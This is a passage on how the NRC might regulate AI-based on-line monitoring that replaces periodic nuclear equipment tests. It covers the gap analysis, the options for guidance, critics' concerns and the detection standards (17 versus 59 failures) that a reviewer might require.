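The Southwest Research Institute's assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) sorts them into eight categories. Some guides assume that a person performs an action, and others set out initial test programmes that might leave AI out. Two other categories, periodic testing and software for critical applications, are directly relevant to a monitor that replaces tests. The institute recommended guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design and checking predictions, and suggested a pilot programme.

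An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred five forms of guidance, ranging from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering all AI. Its least preferred options were revising the guides one by one, relying on AI standards from professional societies, changing nothing and starting a new rulemaking. Dennis recommended addressing topics, such as on-line monitoring, in stages. He also pointed out that the NRC's 2000 evaluation of sensor monitoring can still inform reviews of newer models.

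There is a good argument for this approach. The regulations mostly require results, such as equipment that works when needed, and an owner can already propose monitoring as an alternative to a required test. Binding rules also go out of date. The edition of IEEE 603 that the law requires of newer plants dates from 1991, and a rule about neural networks could be obsolete before the NRC finished writing it.

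Critics answer that flexibility leaves too much undecided. Dennis partly agrees, because without guidance neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. CNSC, ONR and NRC say that existing standards for nuclear AI do not give sufficient assurance where the consequences of failure are high, and they do not expect better ones soon. Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra go further in a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objecting to companies using generative AI to prepare licensing documents and to governments loosening nuclear rules so that data centres get power sooner. Their subject is licensing, but a similar worry applies to monitors. A regulator that decides what evidence is enough only when an application arrives may decide under pressure from the applicant.

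The regulations do not set how many valve failures a monitor must detect without a miss. An owner who wants 18-month tests might aim to match the unavailability of quarterly testing, which takes 17. A reviewer might instead apply the standard that the NRC used for sensor drift in 2000, 95% coverage at 95% confidence, which takes 59. Both are defensible. Guidance on on-line monitoring could settle the number without a new rule, much as the 14 conditions did for sensors.
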